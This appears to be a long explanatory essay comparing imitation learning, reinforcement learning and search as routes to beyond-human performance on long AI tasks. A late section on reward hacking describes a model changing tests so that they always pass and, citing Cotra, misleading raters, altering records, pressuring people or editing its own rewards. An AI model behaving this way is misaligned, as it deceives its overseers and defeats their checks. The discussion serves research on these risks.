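Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a fixed list of policies that includes the expert's. Each policy covers every step of the task, and success at the whole task is worth one point, however long the task is. The learner collects n complete demonstrations and picks any policy that agrees with all of them. A policy that would depart from the expert's in more than 1% of episodes has less than a 0.99ⁿ chance of agreeing with all n. With a million policies on the list, about 1,830 demonstrations are enough to be 99% sure of ruling out every such policy. The learner then scores at most 0.01 points less than the expert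 on average. The calculation doesn't depend on the length of the task, so 1,830 demonstrations are enough whether each has ten steps or 10,000.

Real copying meets these conditions only partly. People vary, and a network may be unable to represent what the expert does, for instance because the expert relied on something missing from the recording. Researchers call this misspecification. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) develops interactive methods for this case, in which the learner acts during training, as in DAgger. A list of a million policies is also tiny compared with what a neural network can represent, and the list probably has to be much longer to include a good policy for running a laboratory than to include one for booking flights. Task length could then matter indirectly, because longer tasks tend to be more complicated.

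Recorded rewards can help too, even without new attempts. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains on a fixed set of recorded actions and their rewards. It estimates how much reward each action leads to and favours those with high estimates, while limiting its use of actions that are rare in the data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared it with plain copying, also for tasks whose total reward doesn't grow with their length.

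When the demonstrations are flawless and nothing more is known about the task, they found no advantage for offline RL. In the worst case, any method that learns from N recorded steps loses an amount proportional to |S|H/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and H is the horizon. This is consistent with the calculation with 1,830 demonstrations, because each complete demonstration supplies about H recorded steps, so the factor of H cancels if we count whole demonstrations instead.

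Offline RL can do better than copying when a task has few *critical states*, situations where only a few actions are good enough. A robot arm can take many different paths towards an object, but it has to be careful when it grips. Copying tries to match the demonstrator's exact choices even during the reach, while a learner with rewards can settle on any action that works there. The proof assumes about one critical state per episode on average, and recordings that cover the situations the best policy reaches and include every action enough times. In a task like walking along a cliff edge, by contrast, every step is critical.

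Offline RL can do even better with imperfect demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues prove that with sufficiently varied, noisy data, its loss can grow with the square root of the horizon, √H, compared with H for copying the same amount of expert data. A horizon 100 times as long would then multiply the loss by 10 rather than 100. This requires data that adequately cover the situations where the best policy spends an appreciable share of its time.

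In tests on three robot manipulation tasks, networks that copied a scripted expert succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time. Offline RL with the same amount of data from a noisy version of the script, including failed attempts, succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time. When offline RL used the same expert data as the copying networks, it succeeded 24%, 50% and 52% of the time, so much of the improvement seems to come from training on failed attempts. The results were closer when the demonstrations came from people. Offline RL was better at hammering (78% against 71%) and worse at opening a door (79% against 86%). Without careful tuning, it often did no better than copying.

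### What the written record leaves out

Published text tends to lack failed attempts labelled with their results. A scientific paper can cover months of work in ten pages. It describes the experiment that worked and gives the argument in its final order, but usually leaves out the equipment that had to be rebuilt, the two ideas that went nowhere and the conversation that led the team to drop them. Yudkowsky's item 32 was about the unspoken thought behind what people say, but on a long project most of the actions go unrecorded as well.

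A model trained on finished work can learn what a good paper looks like without seeing many examples of what researchers do when their results make no sense partway through a project. Software is a partial exception, because public version histories, bug reports and code reviews preserve many intermediate stages. But programmers often share a change only after it works.

Companies can record the work themselves or pay for demonstrations. Cotra's imaginary company might log its employees' screens and keystrokes, and these logs would include the dead ends. The logs wouldn't show what employees think between keystrokes, although a company could pay some of them to think aloud.

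Whether this is practical depends largely on cost. The 1,830 demonstrations in the example above would take one person about a year at an hour each, or about 150 years at a month each. If an hour of skilled work costs $100, the hour-long demonstrations would cost about $180,000 and the month-long ones about $30 million. A large AI developer could pay $30 million for a model to learn one important kind of job, but it would probably need far more demonstrations than the example suggests, and there are many kinds of job.

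A month of recorded work provides thousands of examples of ordinary steps, such as fixing a line of code, but perhaps only one example of deciding whether to abandon a project. A model trained on such recordings should therefore learn the ordinary steps long before it learns the judgement specific to long work. Sinha and colleagues remark that human supervision of much longer tasks used to be too expensive to scale, and they see training on rewards as a way around this. A model's own attempts can be cheaper to collect because the model may finish a person's month of work much faster, although someone or something still has to judge the result.

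### Language models on long but simple tasks

Failures on long tasks could come from poor planning, missing knowledge or mistakes in execution. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needed. They showed it a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

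In one test, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable values), answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

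Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, probably because the text was so long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*, and increasing model size did not eliminate it.

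Self-conditioning resembles the kart's drift but probably has a different cause. The kart goes wrong because its surroundings are unfamiliar. A language model has learned to continue text in the most likely way, and a page full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more wrong sums. If this explanation is right, self-conditioning results directly from training by prediction, and better prediction alone wouldn't remove it.

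Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. With this "thinking" turned on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reward may explain this, since it favours correct answers over likely ones. But the setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. Two findings support this second explanation. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement.

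Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Among other thinking models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540. Such differences in error rate are easy to miss on short tests. They fit measurements by the research organisation METR, which show that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown rapidly.

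Adding numbers is much simpler than most long work. There is one correct plan, and Sinha and colleagues supplied it. Their measure of success also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it doesn't measure how well a model would do when it can fix its mistakes. However, they also report self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents.

### Whether agents can recover from errors

For agents that act in an environment, recovering from mistakes may matter more than task length. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* that the main difficulty comes when an agent has missed a prerequisite or broken the task down wrongly, because trying another plausible action then rarely helps. Their system keeps an explicit record of the agent's goals and can send it back to an earlier one. The agent was more reliable when it could revise its plan as well as its next action.

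How well agents recover from an error depends heavily on whether they are alerted to it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a persistent survival game, most agents eventually recovered when they got an explicit error message. The stronger ones revised their scripts promptly, while weaker ones often just retried until a command worked. They all had more trouble with long, multi-stage work when they got no such prompt. Some read the instructions early on but left out the last few steps after a long, repetitive stage. An explicit progress counter seemed to help them keep track. An agent like this may repair nearly all errors that produce a message and very few of the others, so a single repair rate, like the 90% in the calculation above, can be misleading.

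We also can't assume that more capable models will find their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes the evidence on self-correction without outside feedback as mixed. In one comparison of three models that it cites, GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's errors may have been harder to correct, so this is weak evidence that capability makes self-correction worse, but it is a reason not to infer a high correction rate from high accuracy.

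Some remedies require no further training. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment. An agent that has gone wrong can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with information from the failed attempt, which raised success rates with several models. The method only works where software can restore the environment, so it can't undo the effect of a message that a customer has already read.

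Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train error recovery directly. *ReflectPO* (2026) rewards agents both for completing the task and for recovering from errors. The trained agents learned to notice and repair their own errors "to some extent".

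## How rewarding outcomes can go beyond demonstrations, and what it costs

According to premise 3, rewarding outcomes can take a model further than copying does. In the running example, method C nearly always works, but people almost never use it. Rewarding outcomes can lead the model to favour method C, but only after the model has tried it.

### One update, step by step

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models with *policy gradients*. A basic update goes like this:

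1. The model makes some attempts, choosing actions at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts a *baseline*, often the average reward, from each reward. Researchers call the difference the *advantage*.
4. The program makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

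As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, the rule follows from a short piece of calculus. The expected reward is J = Σ p(a) r(a), where p(a) is the probability of action *a* and r(a) is its reward. Since ∇p = p ∇ln p, the slope of J with respect to the model's adjustable values is

∇J = Σ p(a) r(a) ∇ln p(a)

This is an average over the model's own attempts, so the program can estimate it by sampling. In a task with many steps, the probability of a whole attempt also depends on how the environment responds to each action. Those responses don't depend on the model's adjustable values, so they drop out of the formula. The developer therefore needs only a way to run attempts and score them, not a theory of the task or an example of a good action.

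Let the model start as a perfect copy of the people in the running example, using A (60% success) 90% of the time and B (95% success) 10% of the time, for an average of 63.5%. It keeps a score s(a) for each method and uses that method with probability π(a) = e^s(a) / Σ e^s. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the two methods. After the model tries method *m* and gets reward r, the score of every method *a* changes by

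α (r − b)(1[a = m] − π(a))

Here 1[a = m] is 1 for the method just tried and 0 for the others, b is the baseline, and α is the step size. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh give the same rule. With α = 1 and b = 0.635, a single attempt can change B's score in four ways:

| Result of the attempt | How often it happens | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 54% | −0.037 |
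| A fails | 36% | +0.064 |
| B succeeds | 9.5% | +0.329 |
| B fails | 0.5% | −0.572 |

More than half of all attempts push the model in the wrong direction, because A is common and usually succeeds. But the average push on B is its probability times the difference between its success rate and the overall average, 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.635), or about +0.03. The average push on A is 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.635), which is equal and opposite. If the model follows the average push, it uses B half the time after about 20 updates and 90% of the time after about 40.

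The updates are very noisy. The push from one attempt typically varies by about 0.11, more than three times the average push, so it takes about 50 attempts for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Without the baseline, it would take about 330. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline of this kind reduces the noise without changing the expected update.

### Why the model needs a good starting point

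Now suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of using method C. On average, it makes a million attempts before it first tries C. By then it has long since switched to B and succeeds about 95% of the time, so a success with C beats the average reward by only 0.05. That raises C's probability by about 5%, to 1.05 in a million. At this step size, the model would need tens of millions of attempts before C became common.

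As the model learns to favor B, C also becomes rarer. By the time the model uses B 99% of the time, C's probability has fallen to about one in three million. Researchers call the search for better but unfamiliar actions *exploration*, and this simple form of policy gradients does very little of it. Developers can reward variety or slow the loss of rare actions, but neither method identifies which of the many rare actions is worth trying.

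The problem is much worse if the model starts from random behaviour. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained models to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things, with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. A player already facing a tree has to attack for 60 consecutive actions to collect one log. A policy that attacks half the time at random has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, about one in 10¹⁸. If the reward is for collecting logs and every attempt in a batch fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

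Players in the recorded games collect logs all the time, so a model that copies them does too. Imitation is therefore useful even if it leads to mediocre play, because the model takes good actions often enough for rewards to reinforce them. Imitation can't do this for an action that nobody has demonstrated, unless the model has learned enough from related actions to produce the new one occasionally.

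### What happened in Go and StarCraft

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, combined imitation and reward in AlphaGo, the Go program it described in 2016. It first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, and the network learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then used policy-gradient training to improve a copy of this network through games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had only imitated people. In March 2016, the full program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

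The full AlphaGo program also searched through possible continuations, and the imitation network was more useful than the reinforced network for suggesting moves in that search. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the reinforced network concentrated on the single best one. But DeepMind also used the reinforced network's games to train another network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo is therefore stronger evidence for combining imitation and reward than for using reward alone.

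AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a more direct test of premise 3. It began with random moves and saw no human games. At every turn it searched ahead, and DeepMind trained its network to copy the moves the search selected and to predict the winner. DeepMind also trained a network with the same design on human games. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught player was beating it. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

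The comparison shows that predicting human moves well is different from playing well, as the algebra of imitation suggested it could be. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the self-taught network also learned from its own searches. Yudkowsky opens his list on MIRI's website with a closely related program, AlphaZero. He argues that there was no basis for expecting progress in Go to slow down near human level, where there would be nothing left to learn from people.

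In the strategy game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time. It was a harder case because a game involves thousands of actions and each player sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, which made it better than about 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained it for 44 days against a league of other versions of itself, which brought it above 99.8% of ranked players.

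AlphaStar's imitation stage did well partly because DeepMind selected games by strong players. Reinforcement learning then raised the model above 99.8% of ranked players. This supports the claim that rewarding outcomes can improve a model beyond what imitation achieves. Since some people were still better than AlphaStar, it doesn't support the stronger claim that the model could do what no person can.

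### What reward added in Minecraft

VPT tests the value of a starting point more directly. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to train a model on the many Minecraft videos online, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed. So they paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model to work out each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second model on the labeled video to copy the players.

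The copying model could chop trees and turn the logs into planks. It also made crafting tables, which players need for most of the later tools, but only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for proficient players. Reinforcement therefore had a lot of room to improve the model before it reached the level of the people it had copied.

For the reinforcement stage, Baker and colleagues chose the hard goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The model received a reward for each item on the usual path to the pickaxe, with larger rewards for items near the end. It played about 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of game time.

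A network that started from random values got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from the copying model, reinforcement got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but the model never learned to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think the copying model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed. They got further by first training the model to copy videos of the early game, and only then applying reinforcement:

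| Item | Model after all three stages | People given the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The model did better than the players at the intermediate items but much worse at the final one, so VPT does not show superhuman performance on the whole task. Still, training with reward gave the model abilities that this amount of copying hadn't, and the same reward was nearly useless without the copying.

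Reinforcement could also destroy skills the model would need later. While learning to get logs and planks, it could forget how to make a wooden pickaxe, because it hadn't yet reached the stage where that skill earned a reward. Baker and colleagues therefore penalized the model for moving too far from the copying model's probabilities, a technique AlphaStar had also used. Without the penalty, the model got stuck at the first few items.

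### Why games make reinforcement look easy

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games of Go in three days because each game needs only computing, but a company can't found millions of businesses to see which decisions lead to profits.

A game's score is also exact and quickly available. The rules of Go determine who won, while experts can argue for years about whether a scientific paper was right. VPT's rewards were even easier to assign, because Minecraft records every item a player collects. Many professional tasks don't divide as neatly into useful stages.

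Games with two sides also allow self-play, which keeps the difficulty about right. A player that faces a recent version of itself wins about half of its games, however good it becomes, so there are always successes and failures to compare. A model learning to design drugs has no equally skilled opponent, so someone has to supply a series of problems that are hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that it always fails.

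Skill at one game also transferred poorly to others. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that DeepMind had hoped its Atari system could use what it learned in one game to help with others, but learning one usually made it worse at learning the next. The forecasts of transformative AI relied on pretraining for breadth, and the game results provide little evidence that combining pretraining with reinforcement learning would work.

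### One score for thousands of actions

When a long attempt succeeds or fails, the training algorithm has to determine which actions to make more or less likely. This problem is called *credit assignment*. Lambert writes that the simplest policy-gradient methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes 999 sensible choices and one serious mistake that causes the attempt to fail, training makes all 1,000 choices less likely.

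These unfair adjustments tend to cancel out because sensible choices also appear in successes, but this takes many attempts. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two options in a task where it succeeds about half the time. If the better option raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, it takes about 400 attempts for the difference in success rates to reach two standard errors. If it raises the chance by 1 percentage point, it takes about 40,000. The same attempts provide evidence about every other decision in the task, so each decision doesn't need its own set. Still, 40,000 one-hour attempts would take more than four and a half years of total running time, divided among however many copies of the model the developer runs at once.

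A *value function* can reduce the noise. This is a second network, or another part of the same one, that estimates at each point how much reward is still to come. If the estimate falls sharply after an action, that action gets most of the blame, even though the attempt hasn't finished. This works only if the estimates are accurate, and it is hard to predict halfway through a research project whether it will succeed. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that value functions, which were standard in older work on games, have worked worse than simple policy gradients in language models.

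Long episodes also delay learning, and adding computers can't remove the delay. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but each update should use attempts by the latest version of the model. If an attempt took a month, the 40 updates that moved the running example from A to B would take more than three years. A model may write code much faster than a person, but some tasks depend on processes it can't speed up, such as cells dividing or customers renewing their contracts.

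### Effective horizon length

Cotra tried to quantify this drawback in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks the report probably strongly influenced many AI safety researchers' views. Cotra used the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of processing the model does in place of one second of human thought.

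A simplified version of her formula for the computation needed in training is

C = F × H × N

F is the number of calculations per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and N is the number of data points, which grows with the size of the model. If F is 10¹⁴ and N is 10¹², for example, training takes 10²⁶ calculations with an effective horizon of one second, 3.6 × 10²⁹ with one hour, and about 2.6 × 10³² with 30 days, or 2.6 million times as many as with one second.

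The effective horizon can be shorter or longer than the task. Programming can take days, but tests may show within minutes whether an edit worked. A company's success, however, depends so much on luck that a developer might need results from many companies to tell whether a change to the model had helped. The effective horizon would then be longer than a single attempt.

How soon developers can afford long-horizon training depends heavily on how fast *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. A 2.6-million-fold increase takes about 13 years if effective compute triples every year, and between six and seven if it grows tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later review that used data from 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated this growth. Faster growth would make long-horizon training affordable sooner, but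 it wouldn't change how much more it costs than short-horizon training.

The calculation is also much too pessimistic if the model can learn most of what it needs over short horizons, as in pretraining, which gives feedback on every token. If only one data point in a million needed the 30-day horizon, training would take about 3.6 times as much compute as the one-second version, instead of 2.6 million times as much. So the compute needed depends mainly on how much the model has to learn from long episodes, which could be quite little if it only has to learn when to use skills it already has.

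### Tasks nobody can afford to fail a million times

Some work is too expensive for outcome training even if computing is free. In item 11 of his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky gives the example of building nanotechnology. No developer could pay for a million training runs that fail to build it, so a model that succeeds will have to generalise far beyond the tasks it was trained on.

A million attempts at a one-month project would take about 83,000 years of work. Some actions also change the world so much that nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky adds that the training tasks probably have to be safer than the real task and use fewer resources, which makes them differ from it in more ways.

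He is mainly arguing about safety. If a model's abilities have to carry over from cheap, safe tasks to expensive, dangerous ones, its good behaviour has to carry over too, and he doubts that it will. The argument also complicates the forecast that superhuman performance on long tasks will come from rewarding outcomes. For the most expensive tasks, developers can't directly reward enough outcomes. They can reward the results of simulations, smaller projects and parts of the work, and hope that the resulting skills transfer. A model could then learn to plan from outcome rewards without ever being rewarded for completing anything like its final task.

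This reading makes the forecast more plausible, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the whole project. But it relies on skills transferring from tasks that are easy to repeat to tasks that aren't, and the early game-playing systems mostly lacked that ability. Language models have a better chance, because pretraining gives them knowledge that applies to both kinds of task. How far planning skills transfer is an empirical question that none of the game results resolves.

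### How much information a reward contains

Ord compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In pretraining, a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 provides at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict text reasonably well. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for an entire attempt. Ord estimates that reasoning models at the time of OpenAI's o1 used over 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token.

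Outcome-based reinforcement provides less information per token on longer tasks. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guessed that an attempt at such a task needed around a million output tokens, so the outcome would provide less than one bit of information per million tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits per token, about three million times as much.

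Even one bit is an upper limit, which a reward reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. With success probability p, the average information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1% or 99%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. The formula also shows why method C is so hard to find. Singling out one option in a million takes about 20 bits. If C were the only method that worked, and each attempt provided 0.00002 bits, finding it would take around a million attempts, which matches the simpler calculation.

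Ord's figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb everything in its training data. Some information is also far more valuable than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters. His best guess is that reinforcement can produce great depth in the narrow areas that developers train, but without the broad gains that came from scaling up pretraining.

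*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses the point about value to reply to Ord. Its author once agreed with Ord's reasoning but was puzzled that reinforcement often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates. The essay suggests that almost all the information in pretraining is effectively noise, because it concerns details that don't affect whether the model completes the task. A reward contains very little information, but all of it is about success. The essay calls this explanation speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants.

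Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* support the idea that the necessary changes can be small. They compared ordinary training, which changes all of a network's values, with training a small add-on while leaving the original network fixed. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, an add-on with 3 million values worked as well as changing all 8 billion values in the network. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits.

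Thinking Machines makes the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, all its rewards would fit in less than a megabyte. Ten updates of 512 attempts each would provide at most 5,120 bits, about the size of 640 characters of plain text. That is plenty for choosing among strategies the model can already carry out, though far too little to learn English from.

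*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement can't efficiently teach a model something far from what it already knows, which is why developers first train on examples of similar work. On this view, systems that learned games from scratch needed so many attempts because the rewards had to teach them everything. If this is right, reinforcement needs relatively few attempts to make a model reliable at things it sometimes does, but still needs a great many to discover entirely new methods.

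Developers can try to get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tested this on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that answered questions using a search tool. One reward counted only answers that exactly matched the reference. Two others gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one of these also rewarded the correct format. The exact-match reward gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even when performance was measured by exact matches. This may be because more attempts at the same question received identical rewards, leaving fewer differences for the model to learn from, but the experiment did not establish this. It also involved only one small model and one training dataset.

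In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of improving them. He estimated that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers. He thought the rapid early gains were possible because reinforcement learning had started from such a small scale.

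Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little evidence on how reinforcement scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt the exact ratio. Falling costs make the problem less serious for users, but reinforcement could still be an expensive way to improve a model.

### Why a reward for results also rewards cheating

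The update rule uses the recorded reward but no information about how the model earned it. Suppose the running example also included a method D, where the model changes the test so that it always passes. D would earn a reward of 1 every time, so the same rule that favours B over A would favour D over every other method. Learning to use D would be *reward hacking*. A model that copies people would use D only as often as they do, but a model trained on outcomes will use D more and more once it has found it.

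Cotra lists ways her hypothetical model, Alex, could get high rewards without doing what its developers want. During training, it could tell people what they want to hear or mislead them about how well it did a job. Once deployed, it could alter records to make the results look good, pressure people into giving it higher rewards, or edit the rewards directly. Long tasks create more opportunities for this because more happens before the final score, and the judge sees less of it.

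Developers can give a low reward when they catch the model cheating, but this only helps if they catch it often enough. If D earns 0 when the judge catches it and 1 otherwise, it still earns more than B on average unless the judge catches it more than 5% of the time. On a harder task, where the best honest method succeeds only 10% of the time, the judge would have to catch cheating more than 90% of the time. Cotra also expects penalties to push Alex towards being more patient and calculating, because cheating still gets a high reward when it avoids detection.

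## Searching for better answers and training the model to copy them

A developer could let a model attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt, instead of changing the model with reinforcement learning. If this works well enough, a model trained only to imitate people could outperform them.

### Choosing among several attempts

In *best-of-n*, the model makes n attempts and a verifier keeps the one it scores highest. In the running example, a perfect copy of people succeeds 63.5% of the time. If it makes four independent attempts, all four fail in 0.365⁴, or about 1.8%, of cases. With a perfect verifier, it succeeds about 98.2% of the time, which beats a single attempt by a model that always uses method B. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, which still uses method A more often than method B.

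Without a verifier, nobody knows which attempt worked. Picking one at random leaves the success rate at 63.5%, however many attempts the model makes.

Most real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds on about 64% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every good attempt and 10% of the bad ones. About 95% of the accepted attempts are good, and extra attempts can't raise the success rate above that. Hard tasks need a much better verifier. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failures, about half of the accepted attempts are bad.

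*Majority voting* doesn't need a verifier. The model answers the same question many times, and a program returns the most common answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples is nearly always right. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the vote will nearly always return that answer. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing a business plan.

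*Tree search* scores unfinished attempts and continues the promising ones. Suppose a task takes ten decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, so that one full attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If a verifier can judge only the end result, the model makes about 10,000 decisions for each success. If the verifier can check every decision, the model needs about two tries at each, or 20 in total. Tree search helps Go programs a lot, but it depends on good scores for unfinished work, and DeepSeek gave up on it for its R1 model.

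### Answers the model almost never proposes

Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely, because the answer has to appear among the n attempts. If the model uses method C once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will select it at most 64 times in a million. A pass-or-fail verifier would also give a success with C the same score as a success with B, so it wouldn't favor C over B when both appeared.

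Search can also take a lot of compute on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts and a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion. Search, like reinforcement learning, works best when the model already succeeds occasionally.

### Early results with language models

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) tested best-of-n on school maths problems that take two to eight steps. A version of GPT-3, the generator, was first trained to copy written solutions. It then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the chance that a solution was correct. On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier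 chose one.

A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to copy solutions. The verifier helped only when it had enough training problems. A large generator with a small verifier worked better than a small generator with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse cues.

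Longer training on the written solutions made the generator worse for search. The accuracy of its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply because its solutions became less varied. Training was therefore stopped after two passes through the data.

The smaller model's results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem but declined with more search, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For example, suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. At least one such solution would turn up in about 10% of searches over 100 solutions, 33% of searches over 400 and 96% of searches over 3,200. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked solutions gave better results than using only the highest-scoring one.

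In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) directly compared search with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, starting from about 6,000 human demonstrations. They held a version of premise 1, writing that training on demonstrations alone was "unlikely to lead far beyond human performance". So they also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer.

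Raters preferred best-of-64 answers to those of a model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. When a model trained by reinforcement against the same reward model was compared with the imitation model, raters preferred its answers only 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement with best-of-64 was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. Reinforcement also made the model's answers less varied, and may have led it to exploit flaws in the reward model more.

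Best-of-64 used more computing in this comparison, since it produces 64 answers for every one it returns. Nakano and colleagues did find reinforcement useful when less computing was available for each answer. They also found that carefully tuning the copying model closed much of the gap they had first seen between copying and reinforcement.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. In the raters' opinion, then, a model that copied the demonstrators could do slightly better than them by using search. This still required the raters' judgements, because the reward model learned from them. But an answer can win such comparisons by citing sources that look convincing but don't fairly represent the evidence.

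AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, used search on a much larger scale (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It generated up to a million programs for a problem, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and discarded the ones that failed, which were about 99% of the total. It then grouped the remaining programs that behaved alike and submitted at most ten, mostly from different groups. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, close to the middle of the field.

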